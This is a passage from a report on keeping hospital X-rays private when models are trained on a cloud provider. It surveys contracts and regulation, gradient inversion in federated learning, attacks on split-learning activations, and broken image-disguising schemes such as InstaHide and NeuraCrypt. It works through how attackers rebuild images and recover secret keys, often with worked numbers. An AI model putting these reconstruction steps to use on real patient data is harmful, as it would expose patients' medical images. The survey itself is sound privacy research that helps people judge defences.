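The second dispute is about what a company may have learned from a user. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to part of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on it with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and had used OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the unpublished work, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI denies seeing the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model. According to Kerner, however, OpenAI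 could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI ruled out only the recent prompts.

OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data unless they opt in, but people with individual accounts have to opt out. Even a clear contract would not settle what happened, because Buckmaster cannot inspect OpenAI's training data and OpenAI would struggle to prove that no trace of the work had reached the model.

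### Whether promises are enough

Contracts work best against things a company does openly or as a matter of policy. Anthropic had to put its new rule in its terms, and customers who disliked it moved their work elsewhere. A secret policy of copying customers' data would involve many employees, any of whom might report it. A serious breach of the GDPR can also bring a fine of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

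A company can hide for some time that it trains models on customers' data. Ever, a photo storage app, used its customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to other businesses. Customers had no way to discover this themselves. NBC News exposed it in 2019, and in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the company delete the models and the pictures it had wrongly kept.

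An employee who looks through a folder, or an intruder who copies it, is harder to catch. Google Cloud and CoreWeave promise to report a security incident promptly after becoming aware of it, so the promise doesn't cover a theft that nobody notices. The intruder has signed no contract, so the customer has a contract claim only against the provider, and the terms favour the provider. Google's customers agree in advance that its security suits the risk to their data, and CoreWeave offers its platform "as is" and disclaims liability for customer data.

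Regulators can still punish a provider for letting an intruder in. In March 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million, the regulator's first fine on a data processor. Hackers had used an account without multifactor login to take the personal data of 79,404 people. The ransomware attack visibly disrupted health services in August 2022, yet the fine took more than two and a half years. If someone quietly copied the hospital's X-rays from a GPU server, the regulator would have no known incident to investigate.

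## Keeping the images at home

A hospital can keep its X-rays on its own computers and send the cloud provider only numbers computed from them. It then does not have to rely on the provider's promises about the X-rays.

In federated learning, several organisations each compute gradients on their own data, and a central server combines them into one update of a shared model. A single hospital could similarly compute gradients on its own images and send them to a cloud provider. In split learning, the hospital runs only the first layers of the network and sends the resulting activations to the provider, which runs the rest. Researchers have rebuilt images from both gradients and activations.

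### Why a gradient can contain the image

In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes in every input. The layer computes z = Wx + b, where x is the input, W holds the weights, and b holds one extra adjustable number per neuron, its bias. Let d be how much the error changes as one neuron's z changes. Raising the bias raises z by the same amount, so the bias gradient is d. Raising the weight on a pixel raises z in proportion to that pixel's value, so the weight gradients are d × x. Therefore

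weight gradients ÷ bias gradient = (d × x) ÷ d = x.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.2, 0.9), and the neuron's bias gradient is 0.5. The neuron's weight gradients are then (0.1, 0.45). Without seeing the image, the provider can divide both weight gradients by 0.5 and recover the pixels exactly.

When the model trains on a batch, the provider sees only the sum or average of the images' gradients, so the division gives a mixture of the images. Suppose the batch also contains the image (0.6, 0.1), with a bias gradient of 0.3. The weight gradients add up to (0.28, 0.48) and the bias gradients to 0.8, so the division gives (0.35, 0.6), which is 62.5 per cent of the first image plus 37.5 per cent of the second. If the second bias gradient were −0.3, the result would be (−0.4, 2.1), which is not a possible pair of pixel values. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*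 (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses the fact that the percentages always add up to 100. Each neuron gives a different mixture of the same images, and enough mixtures narrow down what the real images can be.

Many networks use ReLU, a function that outputs zero whenever z is negative, so an image that produces a negative z adds nothing to that neuron's gradients. If only one image in the batch activates the neuron, the division returns that image unmixed. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that then subtracts the recovered image's contribution from all the gradients. This leaves other neurons with only one image each, and the process repeats. Without any tampering, the attack recovered 99.7 per cent of the photographs in batches of 64, 94.7 per cent in batches of 128 and 17.5 per cent in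 batches of 256. Unusual images were recovered first, because they activate neurons that the others do not. In a hospital's data, these might be X-rays of patients with rare conditions.

The network in that experiment had only two layers, random weights and a fully connected first layer. The hospital's ResNet-50 begins with a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave such networks to future work. But ResNet-50 ends with a fully connected layer, and for a batch of one, dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients gives the activations entering it. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) note in *Inverting Gradients* that these activations usually contain some information about the image. The layer's gradients also reveal the label, here the diagnosis.

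### Searching for an image that fits

An attacker can also search for an image that would have produced the gradient. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) start with a random image and label, compute their gradient, and repeatedly adjust both to reduce

‖gradient of the guess − gradient received‖².

The recovered images were almost identical to the originals. The method also recovered sentences from the gradients of BERT, a language model, with a few wrong words. But Zhu and colleagues used small images and untrained networks, and they altered their image network to make the search easier. Batches slowed the search because the order of the images does not affect the gradient, so a batch of eight has 40,320 equally good solutions.

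Geiping and colleagues matched only the gradient's direction, because its length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, and favoured guesses in which neighbouring pixels were similar. They recovered recognisable photographs, one at a time, from a trained network with 152 layers. Two pictures of fish were clear, but they recovered almost nothing usable from a picture of a black swan. Most reconstructions from the averaged gradient of 100 small photographs were unrecognisable, but the researchers showed five in which the object was visible. A few patients may therefore still be exposed even when a large batch protects most of them.

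Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some of these attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them.

### Tests closer to real training

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent test for the hospital's case. It attacked five modern image classifiers at 224 by 224 pixels, with a server that followed the rules. The conditions favoured the attacker, who had the gradient of a single image and already knew its label. Even so, the attacker recovered coarse shapes and colours from only one network, Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that reconstruction almost entirely to noise. Three object detectors also resisted attack under normal training.

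These results come from attacks on only one target image per setting, without image generators. Valadi and several co-authors work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. They warn that their conclusions do not cover common medical set-ups, whose small networks and low-resolution images resemble the cases in which their attack succeeded.

Small design choices affected whether images leaked. In batches of 16 small photographs, a ResNet-18 that normalised its activations before each convolution leaked recognisable images, while the original design, which normalises them afterwards, did not. The hospital's ResNet-50 normally follows the original design. However, the original ResNet-18 also leaked when its normalisation layers used fixed averages instead of the current batch's, and developers often fix these averages when fine-tuning on small batches.

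Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, prove an upper limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. For 64 images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size-dependent part of the limit is 56 times as large as for one image of 32 by 32. This is weak evidence that large batches protect patients, because the limit covers the combined error of the whole batch, which would grow at that rate even if each pixel were recovered equally well. Their experiments are better evidence, since larger batches and higher resolutions also made attacks less successful there.

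Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, that these attacks work only early in training. Guo and colleagues explain that a well-trained network tends to produce similar gradients for different images. But Geiping and colleagues did recover single images from trained networks, so training probably reduces the risk without eliminating it. A provider that receives gradients from the start may still be able to recover X-rays, because the first pass over the data includes every one. The hospital could run the first few passes itself. It could also take several training steps before sending each update, which Du and colleagues prove makes reconstruction harder.

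Attackers can also use an image generator to fill in detail missing from the gradient, though the generator may invent some of it. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies this method to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It shows images reconstructed from batches of 4 and 16, and faces reconstructed at 128 by 128 pixels. Guo and colleagues tested this kind of fine-tuning and recovered low-resolution images but failed to recover larger photographs.

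The hospital can add noise to its gradients before sending them to the provider, which also lets it use differential privacy without trusting the provider to add the noise. Zhu and colleagues found that noise strong enough to stop their attack cut a network's accuracy from 76.3 to 45.3 per cent. Noise with a tenth of the variance left accuracy at 73.3 per cent but did not stop the attack. Rounding the gradients to 8 bits stopped it but reduced accuracy to 53.7 per cent. However, Du and colleagues report that simple processing such as rounding can defeat the best attacks without harming accuracy, so the loss of accuracy seems to depend on the method.

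Regulators have to judge these risks with incomplete evidence. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023 the Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might expose sensitive information, though extracting it would be difficult. The project was not extended. The pilot used tables of patient data, so the tests on photographs don't show whether the authority was too cautious.

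### Servers that alter the model

In federated learning the server sends the model to its clients, so a malicious server can alter it first. Geiping and colleagues list several ways to do this. The server can put a fully connected layer at the front, then recover the input by dividing one of that layer's gradients by another. In some designs it can set the convolutional layers to pass the image through unchanged. It can also swap two rows of weights in the final layer, so that the network misclassifies two labels and produces larger, more informative gradients.

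Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi changed mainly the biases in the first layer, so that fewer images activated each neuron. This raised recovery to 98 per cent for batches of 300 photographs, without needing any sample of the client's data. Secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of all clients' gradients, does not necessarily prevent reconstruction. *ARES* (2026) reports reconstructing images from sums over 320 and 640 images, with errors equivalent to about half a brightness level out of 255. If only one hospital takes part, the sum is computed only from its own X-rays.

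Clients can check the model they receive for tampering. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) detects it from improbable patterns in the weights and unusual changes in the error and gradients. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that, with suitable detection, malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems. Both papers predate the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, so they do not show whether their detectors would catch it. A hospital working alone can avoid the problem by designing the network itself and keeping its own copy of the weights, so it never loads a model from the provider.

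### Sending activations instead

Activations can reveal more than gradients because, as *LightSplit* (2026) points out, the provider receives a separate set for each image instead of a sum over the batch. The first layer of ResNet-50 and the pooling step after it turn an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels into 200,704 numbers, four for every pixel. The provider also needs the diagnoses to compute the error, unless the hospital runs the last layer as well.

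A provider that has the weights of the hospital's layers can guess an image, run it through those layers and adjust it until the activations match the ones the hospital sent. It can also train a network to turn activations back into images. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes both methods.

The hospital would normally keep the weights of its own layers secret, but later attacks work without them. UnSplit needs only the design of the layers, and alternates between improving an estimate of the weights and an estimate of the image. FORA uses public images to train a substitute for the hospital's layers. SDAR also trains a substitute, using the provider's half of the network, which was trained alongside the hospital's half and retains information about the private images.

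In 2021, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi published feature-space hijacking, an attack that a malicious provider can use. In normal split learning, the provider sends back gradients that the hospital uses to adjust its layers. The malicious provider first uses similar public images, such as chest X-rays, to train an encoder that turns images into activations and a decoder that turns activations back into images. It then sends gradients that gradually make the hospital's layers behave like its encoder, so that the decoder can turn the hospital's activations into pictures of its patients. The hospital cannot easily tell, because it does not see how the provider computed the gradients. *LightSplit* reports that SDAR matches the quality of this attack without tampering, so a hospital would not be safe even if it could spot such gradients.

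Some systems combine the two arrangements, with clients sending weight updates as well as activations. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025) notes that this makes the images easier to reconstruct, since an attacker can use both.

Proposed defences change the activations before they leave the client. *LightSplit* uses orthogonal projections, which can discard part of the information, and *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) uses a diffusion model to obscure activations from medical scans. *DiffusedSplitFed* was tested only against attackers trained on activations from the first training round, so a provider that collected them throughout training might do better.

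Tests against known attacks cannot rule out a better one. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, instead calculate a minimum error for any attacker, even one who knows the client's layers and what such images generally look like. The calculation measures how strongly information survives in each direction, meaning each independent way in which an image can vary. Suppose there are two directions, with strengths of 100 and 1, and ignore the attacker's general knowledge. An earlier formula gives a minimum average squared error of

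2 ÷ (100 + 1) ≈ 0.02,

while the new one gives

(1/100 + 1/1) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.5.

The new formula correctly accounts for the direction that the client's layers almost discard. Without added noise, however, the guaranteed minimum error is zero unless the layers discard some directions completely. A first layer that produces four numbers per pixel probably discards very little. Adding noise raises the minimum error but also obscures what the rest of the network needs to learn. Hwang and colleagues cite a proof by Carlini and colleagues that no scheme of this kind can make images strongly indistinguishable from one another and remain useful for training.

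### How much computing the hospital saves

A hospital that keeps its images and sends only gradients to the cloud provider still does almost all the computation. Training ResNet-50 takes about 12 billion multiplications per image, so the hospital would do nearly 800 billion for a batch of 64. The provider would only update 25 million weights with a few operations each, roughly 0.01 per cent of the work. A hospital with enough GPUs to compute the gradients could also update the weights itself and send the provider nothing. Federated learning is worthwhile when several hospitals have their own GPUs and want to learn from data that they are not allowed to share.

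With split learning, the saving depends on how many layers the hospital keeps. The table gives estimates for ResNet-50 and 100,000 X-rays, at 4 bytes per number.

| Layers the hospital runs | Hospital's share of the computing | Numbers sent per X-ray | Upload per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 200,704 | 80 GB |
| 10 | 19% | 802,816 | 321 GB |
| 22 | 44% | 401,408 | 161 GB |
| 40 | 80% | 200,704 | 80 GB |
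| 49 | Nearly 100% | 2,048 | 0.8 GB |

If the hospital also trains its own layers, then on every pass it downloads gradients the same size as the activations it uploads. The hospital saves the most computation by running only one layer, but the activations are then closest to the original image. Running 22 layers would probably protect the X-rays better, but the hospital would need GPUs for almost half the computation and a fast connection throughout training.

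Split learning makes more sense for very large models. In a language model with 80 similar layers, running two of them at home takes only 2.5 per cent of the computing, and the rest may not fit on any machine the customer owns. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers this use, but lists nine attacks that require only access to the activations.

For the pneumonia classifier, the hospital may not need a provider. It could download a ResNet-50 trained on public images, run each X-ray through the first 49 layers once, and save the 2,048 numbers that come out. An ordinary computer can easily train the last layer on those numbers. This takes about a ninetieth of the computing needed to train the full network for 30 passes over the images. The result may be less accurate, because the first 49 layers never adapt to X-rays. If the hospital needs to train every layer, it has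 to buy GPUs or find a way to use the provider's without exposing the images.

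## Disguising images before upload

If the hospital needs the provider's GPUs for every layer of the network, it has to send some form of each X-ray. In image disguising, the hospital transforms each image with a secret key on its own computer and uploads only the result. People should be unable to read the transformed images, but a network should still be able to learn from them. Instance encoding is the general term for schemes that transform each example before training, and it also covers the activations sent to the provider in split learning. Disguising takes less work for the hospital than split learning because the hospital transforms each image once, without a GPU, and the provider runs ordinary training code on the result.

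### How Disguised-Nets works

Sharma and Chen's scheme, Disguised-Nets, cuts each image into small square blocks. It can shuffle the blocks in the same order for every image, but someone might reassemble them by matching the colours and textures at their edges. The scheme therefore also multiplies each block by a secret matrix. Each position in the image has its own matrix and all images share the same set, so the key consists of the matrices and the shuffle order.

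The matrices are orthogonal. If you draw a column of pixel values as an arrow, an orthogonal matrix turns or mirrors the arrow without changing its length. Suppose the top left block of an X-ray is 2 by 2 pixels, with columns (100, 100) and (50, 20), and the secret matrix for that position has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The first column becomes

(0.6 × 100 − 0.8 × 100, 0.8 × 100 + 0.6 × 100) = (−20, 140),

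and the second becomes (14, 52). The provider receives only these new columns. The distance between any two columns also stays the same, so blocks that looked alike before still resemble each other afterwards. That is probably why a network can learn from them, though Sharma and Chen offer no theory of it.

Multiplying a column of zeros by any matrix gives zeros, so a white digit on a black background shows through the disguise. To prevent this, the owner can add random noise between 0 and a chosen maximum to every pixel before the multiplication, drawing new values for each image.

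The finished model works only on images disguised with the same key. The hospital therefore has to disguise every new X-ray before asking for a diagnosis, and a thief who copied the weights would need the key to use them. The class-membership attack described earlier also failed on these models when Sharma and Chen tried it with undisguised images.

Disguising the CIFAR-10 photographs lowered accuracy from 93.4 to 89.3 per cent. On photographs of 12 people's faces, accuracy fell from 94.3 to 90.6 per cent, but that test set had only 150 images, so the gap is five or six photographs. Both tests used 2 by 2 blocks with noise and no shuffling, because shuffling lowered accuracy on photographs, especially on CIFAR-10. Only the handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, were disguised with shuffling as well as matrices and noise, and the model reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on them.

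### Testing whether anyone can recognise the images

Sharma and Chen measure how well a disguise hides images by using a neural network in place of a person trying to recognize them. They train this "examiner" on the original images and then test how accurately it classifies the disguised ones. They define visual privacy as 1 minus this accuracy, so with ten equally common classes, an examiner that guesses at random gives a score of 0.9. Scores were high for almost all the settings they tried.

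The test is easy to pass because the network used in it was never trained on disguised images. The customer's own model, which was, classifies 89.3 per cent of disguised CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the provider has that model. The provider lacks only the class names, which it may be able to guess. The test network also receives the disguised pixels as they are, whereas a provider could do some arithmetic on them first.

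### What the secret matrices leave unchanged

The calculations here are not from Sharma and Chen's paper, but anyone can check them by hand. The original columns have lengths

√(100² + 100²) = 141.4 and √(50² + 20²) = 53.9.

The disguised columns, (−20, 140) and (14, 52), have exactly the same lengths as the originals. Brighter columns are longer, so a provider without the key can calculate every column's length and use the results as a brightness map. For a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray in 2 by 2 blocks, the map is 224 pixels wide and 112 high and would look like a slightly squashed X-ray. With 8 by 8 blocks, it is only 28 pixels high and much coarser.

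Moderate noise does not remove the map of light and dark areas. With noise of up to 25 added to each pixel value, a column of two black pixels has a length of at most about 35, while the column (100, 100) has a length between about 141 and 177. Shuffling the blocks hides more because it scatters them across the image. But the order is the same for every image, so the provider could look for blocks whose brightness rises and falls together across 100,000 X-rays, which are probably neighbours.

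The provider can also use the lengths to check whether a particular image is in the dataset. Suppose the hospital had added some public chest X-rays to its own, as developers often do when they have too few examples. The provider could download the public collection, calculate the column lengths for each image and look for matches among the uploads. Without noise, the match would be exact. The provider would then have both an original image and its disguised version, which a known-pair attack requires.

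One such pair can be enough. For each position,

secret matrix = disguised block × inverse of original block.

For the example block, this returns the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) exactly. The calculation works whenever the original block has an inverse, which for 2 by 2 blocks means that neither column is a multiple of the other. A plain black corner has no inverse, but another pair may have a usable block there. Because all images share the same matrices, a technician who was once a patient and kept a copy of the X-ray could use it to uncover everyone else's. Sharma and Chen assume that the provider has no such pairs and knows nothing about the images beforehand. They leave the effect of leaked pairs to later work.

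With 2 by 2 blocks, the provider may not even need a pair, because the matrix that disguises each block depends only on an angle and whether the block is mirrored. Trying every whole degree, mirrored and not, takes 720 attempts per position, and the closest attempt gets each pixel right to within about three brightness levels out of 255. Sharma and Chen argue that nobody could guess the key, but their formula gives about 2⁶⁴ possibilities for a 2 by 2 matrix of 32-bit numbers, far more than the provider would have to try.

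The provider can also estimate the secret matrix's angle from averages. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same average brightness over a large dataset, say 120 and 118, so the average column points at close to 45 degrees. Disguising changes that average to (−22.4, 166.8), which points at 97.6 degrees. Subtracting 45 gives an estimate of 52.6 degrees, close to the true angle of 53.1. Turning every block back by 52.6 degrees nearly restores the image. If the matrix also mirrored the block, each pixel would change places with its neighbour above or below, which is barely visible. Noise doesn't affect the estimate, because it raises both averages by the same amount.

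This shortcut assumes that the owner disguises ordinary brightness values and has not first subtracted the average image. Larger blocks also make it harder, because a 4 by 4 orthogonal matrix has 6 adjustable numbers and an 8 by 8 one has 28, so a single average is not enough to determine the matrix. Other methods exist for these cases. *DECOY* (Segalini, Soi and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Liu and colleagues that finds the directions in which the disguised data vary most and aligns them with the same directions in sample data. A provider could use public chest X-rays as the samples.

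### Medical images

*Secure-by-Disguise* (Rojas, He and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on medical images, which earlier work had largely neglected. It used microscope images of breast tissue, photographs of wounds and colonoscopy images, all resized to 256 by 256 pixels. Keke Chen co-wrote both this paper and Disguised-Nets.

They compared the secret matrices with AES, a standard cipher, which they applied to each block separately. For classification they report the F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms. For segmentation, in which the network outlines a polyp or wound, they report the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted outline matches the doctor's and 0 when the two do not overlap.

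| Task | Score on original images | With secret matrices | With AES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying breast tissue | 0.92 to 0.97 | About 10% lower | Close to guessing |
| Outlining polyps in colonoscopy | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.25 |
| Outlining diabetic foot wounds | 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.69 | 0.62 to 0.63 |

A loss of 10 per cent might be tolerable in a research project, but it would be serious in a diagnostic tool. The loss was similar for all four image classifiers tested. The hospital's pneumonia network is also a classifier, so its loss would probably be similar, though the study did not include X-rays.

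Performance on outlining dropped more, probably because outlining depends on exact positions within the image and the matrices mix neighbouring pixels. Outlining also creates a separate privacy risk because its training labels are drawings of the lesion. Rojas and colleagues transform those drawings only when the disguise moves parts of the image, as shuffling does. Without shuffling, the provider receives the outline of each patient's polyp in plaintext.

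AES did badly because, by design, it encrypts two blocks that differ in one pixel to unrelated values, which destroys the similarities that a network learns from. Only repetition remains, because Rojas and colleagues used a mode in which the same block at the same position always gives the same output. This repetition may explain why networks kept some accuracy on the AES-encrypted wound photographs, if those contain large uniform areas.

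Disguising images adds little computing time. With 4 by 4 blocks it took 74 milliseconds per image, so the hospital's 100,000 X-rays would take about two hours. With 64 by 64 blocks it took less than 4 milliseconds per image. In one comparison with 2 by 2 blocks, training on disguised images reached its best result after 14 passes over the data, compared with 13 for the originals, though the model then began to overfit sooner. Neither changing the block size nor adding noise below the highest level tested had much effect on classification.

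### A known-pair attack that got worse with more pairs

Rojas and colleagues also gave an attacker up to 100 pairs of original and disguised images, with 2 by 2 blocks. The attacker used linear regression to estimate the secret matrices, finding those that best turned the originals into the disguised versions, and then used them to restore other images. The restored images were evaluated with an examiner network trained on original images.

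The attack failed. With three pairs or fewer, the examiner's F1 score on restored breast images was about 0.50, roughly what guessing between two classes would give. With 100 pairs, it fell to about 0.45. Restored colonoscopy images had Dice scores near zero, with or without noise, and the study's example pictures showed little recognisable anatomy.

This is hard to reconcile with the algebra. Without noise, one pair with an invertible block determines a matrix exactly, and further pairs should give the same matrix. With noise, the first estimates would be rough, but more pairs should improve them. Rojas and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate as the regression fits a high-dimensional transformation, and that the size and complexity of medical images make the matrices harder to estimate. But a 2 by 2 matrix has only four entries. A 256 by 256 image has 16,384 positions to solve, and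 every leaked pair supplies a block for each of them, so a larger image adds more small problems without making each one harder.

A fault in how the experiment stored or processed the images seems more likely. Disguised values can be negative, like the −20 in the example, or above 255, and ordinary image files can't store such values. If the software cut them off, or rescaled each image separately to fit, the disguised image would no longer be a matrix times the original, which is the relationship the regression relies on. Leaving the blocks shuffled would have a similar effect, since the attacker would compare each original block with the wrong disguised one.

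The network used to score the recovered images might also be at fault, because a network trained on clean images can fail on a recognisable picture with the wrong contrast. That would explain the scores but not the appearance of the recovered images. Rojas and colleagues say that the behaviour needs further investigation. They have published their code, so someone could settle the question by disguising one image and reversing the disguise by hand. Until then, the algebra is better evidence of how secure the disguise is than the failed attack. The same attack had partly recovered digits and small photographs in earlier work on Disguised-Nets.

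### InstaHide

InstaHide, published by Huang, Song, Li and Arora in 2020, mixes images instead of multiplying them by a secret matrix. The owner scales every pixel to lie between −1 and 1, blends two private images with several public ones using random proportions that add up to 1, and then flips the sign of each pixel at random. The label is also a blend, such as 0.3 of one class and 0.2 of another. The owner repeats this with fresh random choices until each private image is in dozens of mixtures, because a network needs many versions to learn well. InstaHide took second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize.

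InstaHide's inventors released a challenge of 5,000 mixtures made from 100 private images, with six images in each mixture, their strongest setting. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020), Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered all 100 private images in under an hour. The recovered images were nearly identical to the originals.

The attack begins by taking the absolute value of each pixel. A pixel of 0.3 appears in the mixture as 0.3 or −0.3, and its absolute value is 0.3 either way, so the random sign flips hide only the original sign.

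Next, the attacker has to find out which mixtures share a private image. Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network on mixtures of their own, made from public images, to judge whether two mixtures had a source image in common. It was right 91 per cent of the time. Comparing all 5,000 mixtures with one another took ten minutes. They grouped the mixtures that matched, and a further network then compared each mixture with four members of a group at once, which raised the accuracy to 96 per cent. Since each mixture contains two private images, each private image appears in about

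5,000 × 2 ÷ 100 = 100 mixtures.

The remaining step is to solve a large set of equations, with 5,000 known values and only 100 unknown ones for each pixel position. The blended labels largely reveal the proportions, and the public images act as random noise that averages out. A program adjusts its guess for the 100 private images until the unexplained noise is as small as possible. A tiny network then corrects the colours.

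The InstaHide paper argued that an attacker would have to search through combinations of public images, so mixing in more of them would make the search hopeless. The attack by Carlini and colleagues doesn't need this search. They found that it even worked better with more public images, because the sum of those images then behaves more like the simple noise that the attack's equations assume.

Releasing only one mixture per private image removes the repetition, but the scheme remained vulnerable to an attacker who has the public images. With four images per mixture, Carlini and colleagues first trained a network to guess the missing signs, then repeatedly subtracted whichever public image looked most like the mixture. They identified all three public images in 69 per cent of cases, and in those cases they recovered an almost clean copy of the private image.

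Another possible fix is to shift, crop or rotate each private image differently every time it is mixed, so that its pixels no longer line up across mixtures. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* that this easily defeated the original attack. They trained one network to match mixtures by the centre of the image, which shifts disturb less than the edges, and another to align and clean up the matching ones. This new attack recovered the private images despite the shifts. When pixels moved by up to a tenth of the image's width or height, the matching network was right 92 per cent of the time, against at most 71 per cent for the older design.

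### NeuraCrypt

NeuraCrypt disguises images with a neural network. The hospital gives the network secret random weights, never trains it, and passes small patches of each X-ray through it. The provider trains a transformer on the outputs. Unlike the secret matrices, the network is not linear, so nobody can recover it by inverting a block.

*NeuraCrypt* (2021) tests an attack in which leaked pairs of original and disguised images are used to train a network to imitate the secret network that disguises the images. On two large chest X-ray collections, the imitation's error was a quarter of a simple baseline's. The paper concludes that the scheme "cannot defend against plaintext attacks" and therefore assumes, like Disguised-Nets, that no pairs leak.

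The scheme's inventors also set a public challenge. Carlini, Garg and colleagues solved it perfectly in *NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021) and showed that the scheme fails the formal privacy definitions its inventors proposed. Their attack starts with only a 1 per cent advantage over guessing and improves in several steps, helped by flaws in the scheme's design, until it is always right. According to Segalini and colleagues, attacks of this kind match disguised images to known originals. This is harmful because the matched pairs are what an attacker needs to imitate the secret network. A provider could get the originals from a public X-ray collection if the hospital had included some of those images in its upload.

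### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Breaking existing schemes doesn't prove that a better one is impossible, so Carlini and colleagues also asked what any instance encoding could achieve. They used indistinguishability, a standard from cryptography that good ciphers meet. It requires that someone who picks two messages and receives the encrypted form of one of them cannot tell which it was. They proved that no useful encoding can meet this standard, except in special cases.

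In the most general theorem, the attacker names a labelling rule, such as "pneumonia or not", and proposes two datasets that differ in one example. Both versions of that example have the same label, so the label gives nothing away. The owner encodes one of the datasets. If a network trained on the result is right even 51 per cent of the time, and the method works for different labelling rules, an attacker can do better than a coin toss by at least roughly

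0.99 ÷ (3 × number of examples).

For the hospital's 100,000 X-rays, that raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 per cent to about 50.00033 per cent. The increase is too large to meet cryptographic standards, but it would be of little use to a snooping technician. It is only the guaranteed minimum leak, and particular schemes may leak far more.

A stronger theorem concerns single images. It assumes that networks can learn many unrelated yes-or-no questions from the encoded images, such as whether the heart is enlarged, whether the patient is over 60 and whether a certain scanner took the picture. The attacker trains one network per question and uses them all on an encoded image. The answers form a rough fingerprint, which the attacker compares with the true answers for a known X-ray. The right X-ray agrees on most questions and a random one on about half. The gap between the attacker's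 hit rate and false-alarm rate is at least

0.99 − (networks' error rate ÷ 0.5)

when there are many such questions and each splits the images evenly. If the networks are wrong on 10 per cent of encoded images, the gap is 0.79, which is close to certainty. However, the attacker in this proof can have images of its own choosing encoded, and a provider without the key normally cannot do that. The theorem bears most directly on schemes that work without a lasting key, such as InstaHide.

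An encoding designed to answer only one question can be perfectly private. The hospital could replace each X-ray with the word "pneumonia" or "normal", and a network would easily learn from that. But the hospital would already have to know the diagnoses, so it would have nothing to outsource. Carlini and colleagues prove more generally that either an attacker can distinguish the encoded images, or anyone could efficiently extract a nearly perfect classifier from the encoding. If no method can diagnose pneumonia with more than 95 per cent accuracy, a network trained on indistinguishable encodings would do little better than chance.

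None of the theorems shows that a provider can rebuild an X-ray from its encoded version, and Carlini and colleagues explicitly leave open whether an encoding could prevent this. Their attacks on InstaHide and the work on NeuraCrypt concern only those schemes. The hospital could therefore still hope for an encoding that reveals some facts about a patient but never the image, though it cannot expect one that protects as well as encryption does and still produces a useful model.

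### Guaranteeing a minimum error

Some recent work aims for this weaker goal. The minimum-error formula of Hwang and colleagues, discussed earlier with split learning, gives no guarantee for Disguised-Nets without noise, because an orthogonal matrix discards no information. The protection then depends entirely on keeping the key secret.

An encoding that discards information can do better. In one test, Hwang and colleagues used random data with a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker who saw nothing could always guess the average, with an average squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. If an encoder without noise keeps half of the independent directions in the data and discards the other half, the formula guarantees an error of at least

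½ × 0.04 = 0.02.

The best possible attack on these data had exactly the guaranteed minimum error. On digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, no attack had an error below the minimum, but the attacks' errors were often well above it, especially for encoders with many layers.

The guaranteed minimum error does not measure whether anyone would recognise the image. Hwang and colleagues point out that on handwritten digits an attacker can score a fairly low error by drawing white squiggles on a black background. They suggest using the natural logarithm of the error of an attacker who sees nothing divided by the guaranteed minimum. Zero means that the encoding gives nothing away by this measure, and the example above gives ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = 0.69. The guarantee is also an average, so a few unusual X-rays might still be easy to rebuild. The hospital would also have to discard directions that don't matter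 for diagnosing pneumonia, and it may not know which those are before it has trained a model.

Segalini and colleagues keep the secret rotation but first remove the clues it would leave behind. Their method, DECOY, protects the values that a model learns to predict, not images, and the provider sees the inputs. A hospital could, for example, use it to train a model that predicts demand for heart care from public air-quality readings while hiding its admission records.

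They first show how much older methods leak to a provider who knows only the range of the hidden values. One attack finds the direction in which the encoded values vary most and stretches it to fit the known range. Against secret rotations with noise, its average squared error was 0.61 times that of always guessing the middle of the range, and against two other encodings it was about 0.67 times. Adding noise alone protected the values much less, with a ratio of 0.05, because the provider trained a model on the noisy values and the noise averaged out.

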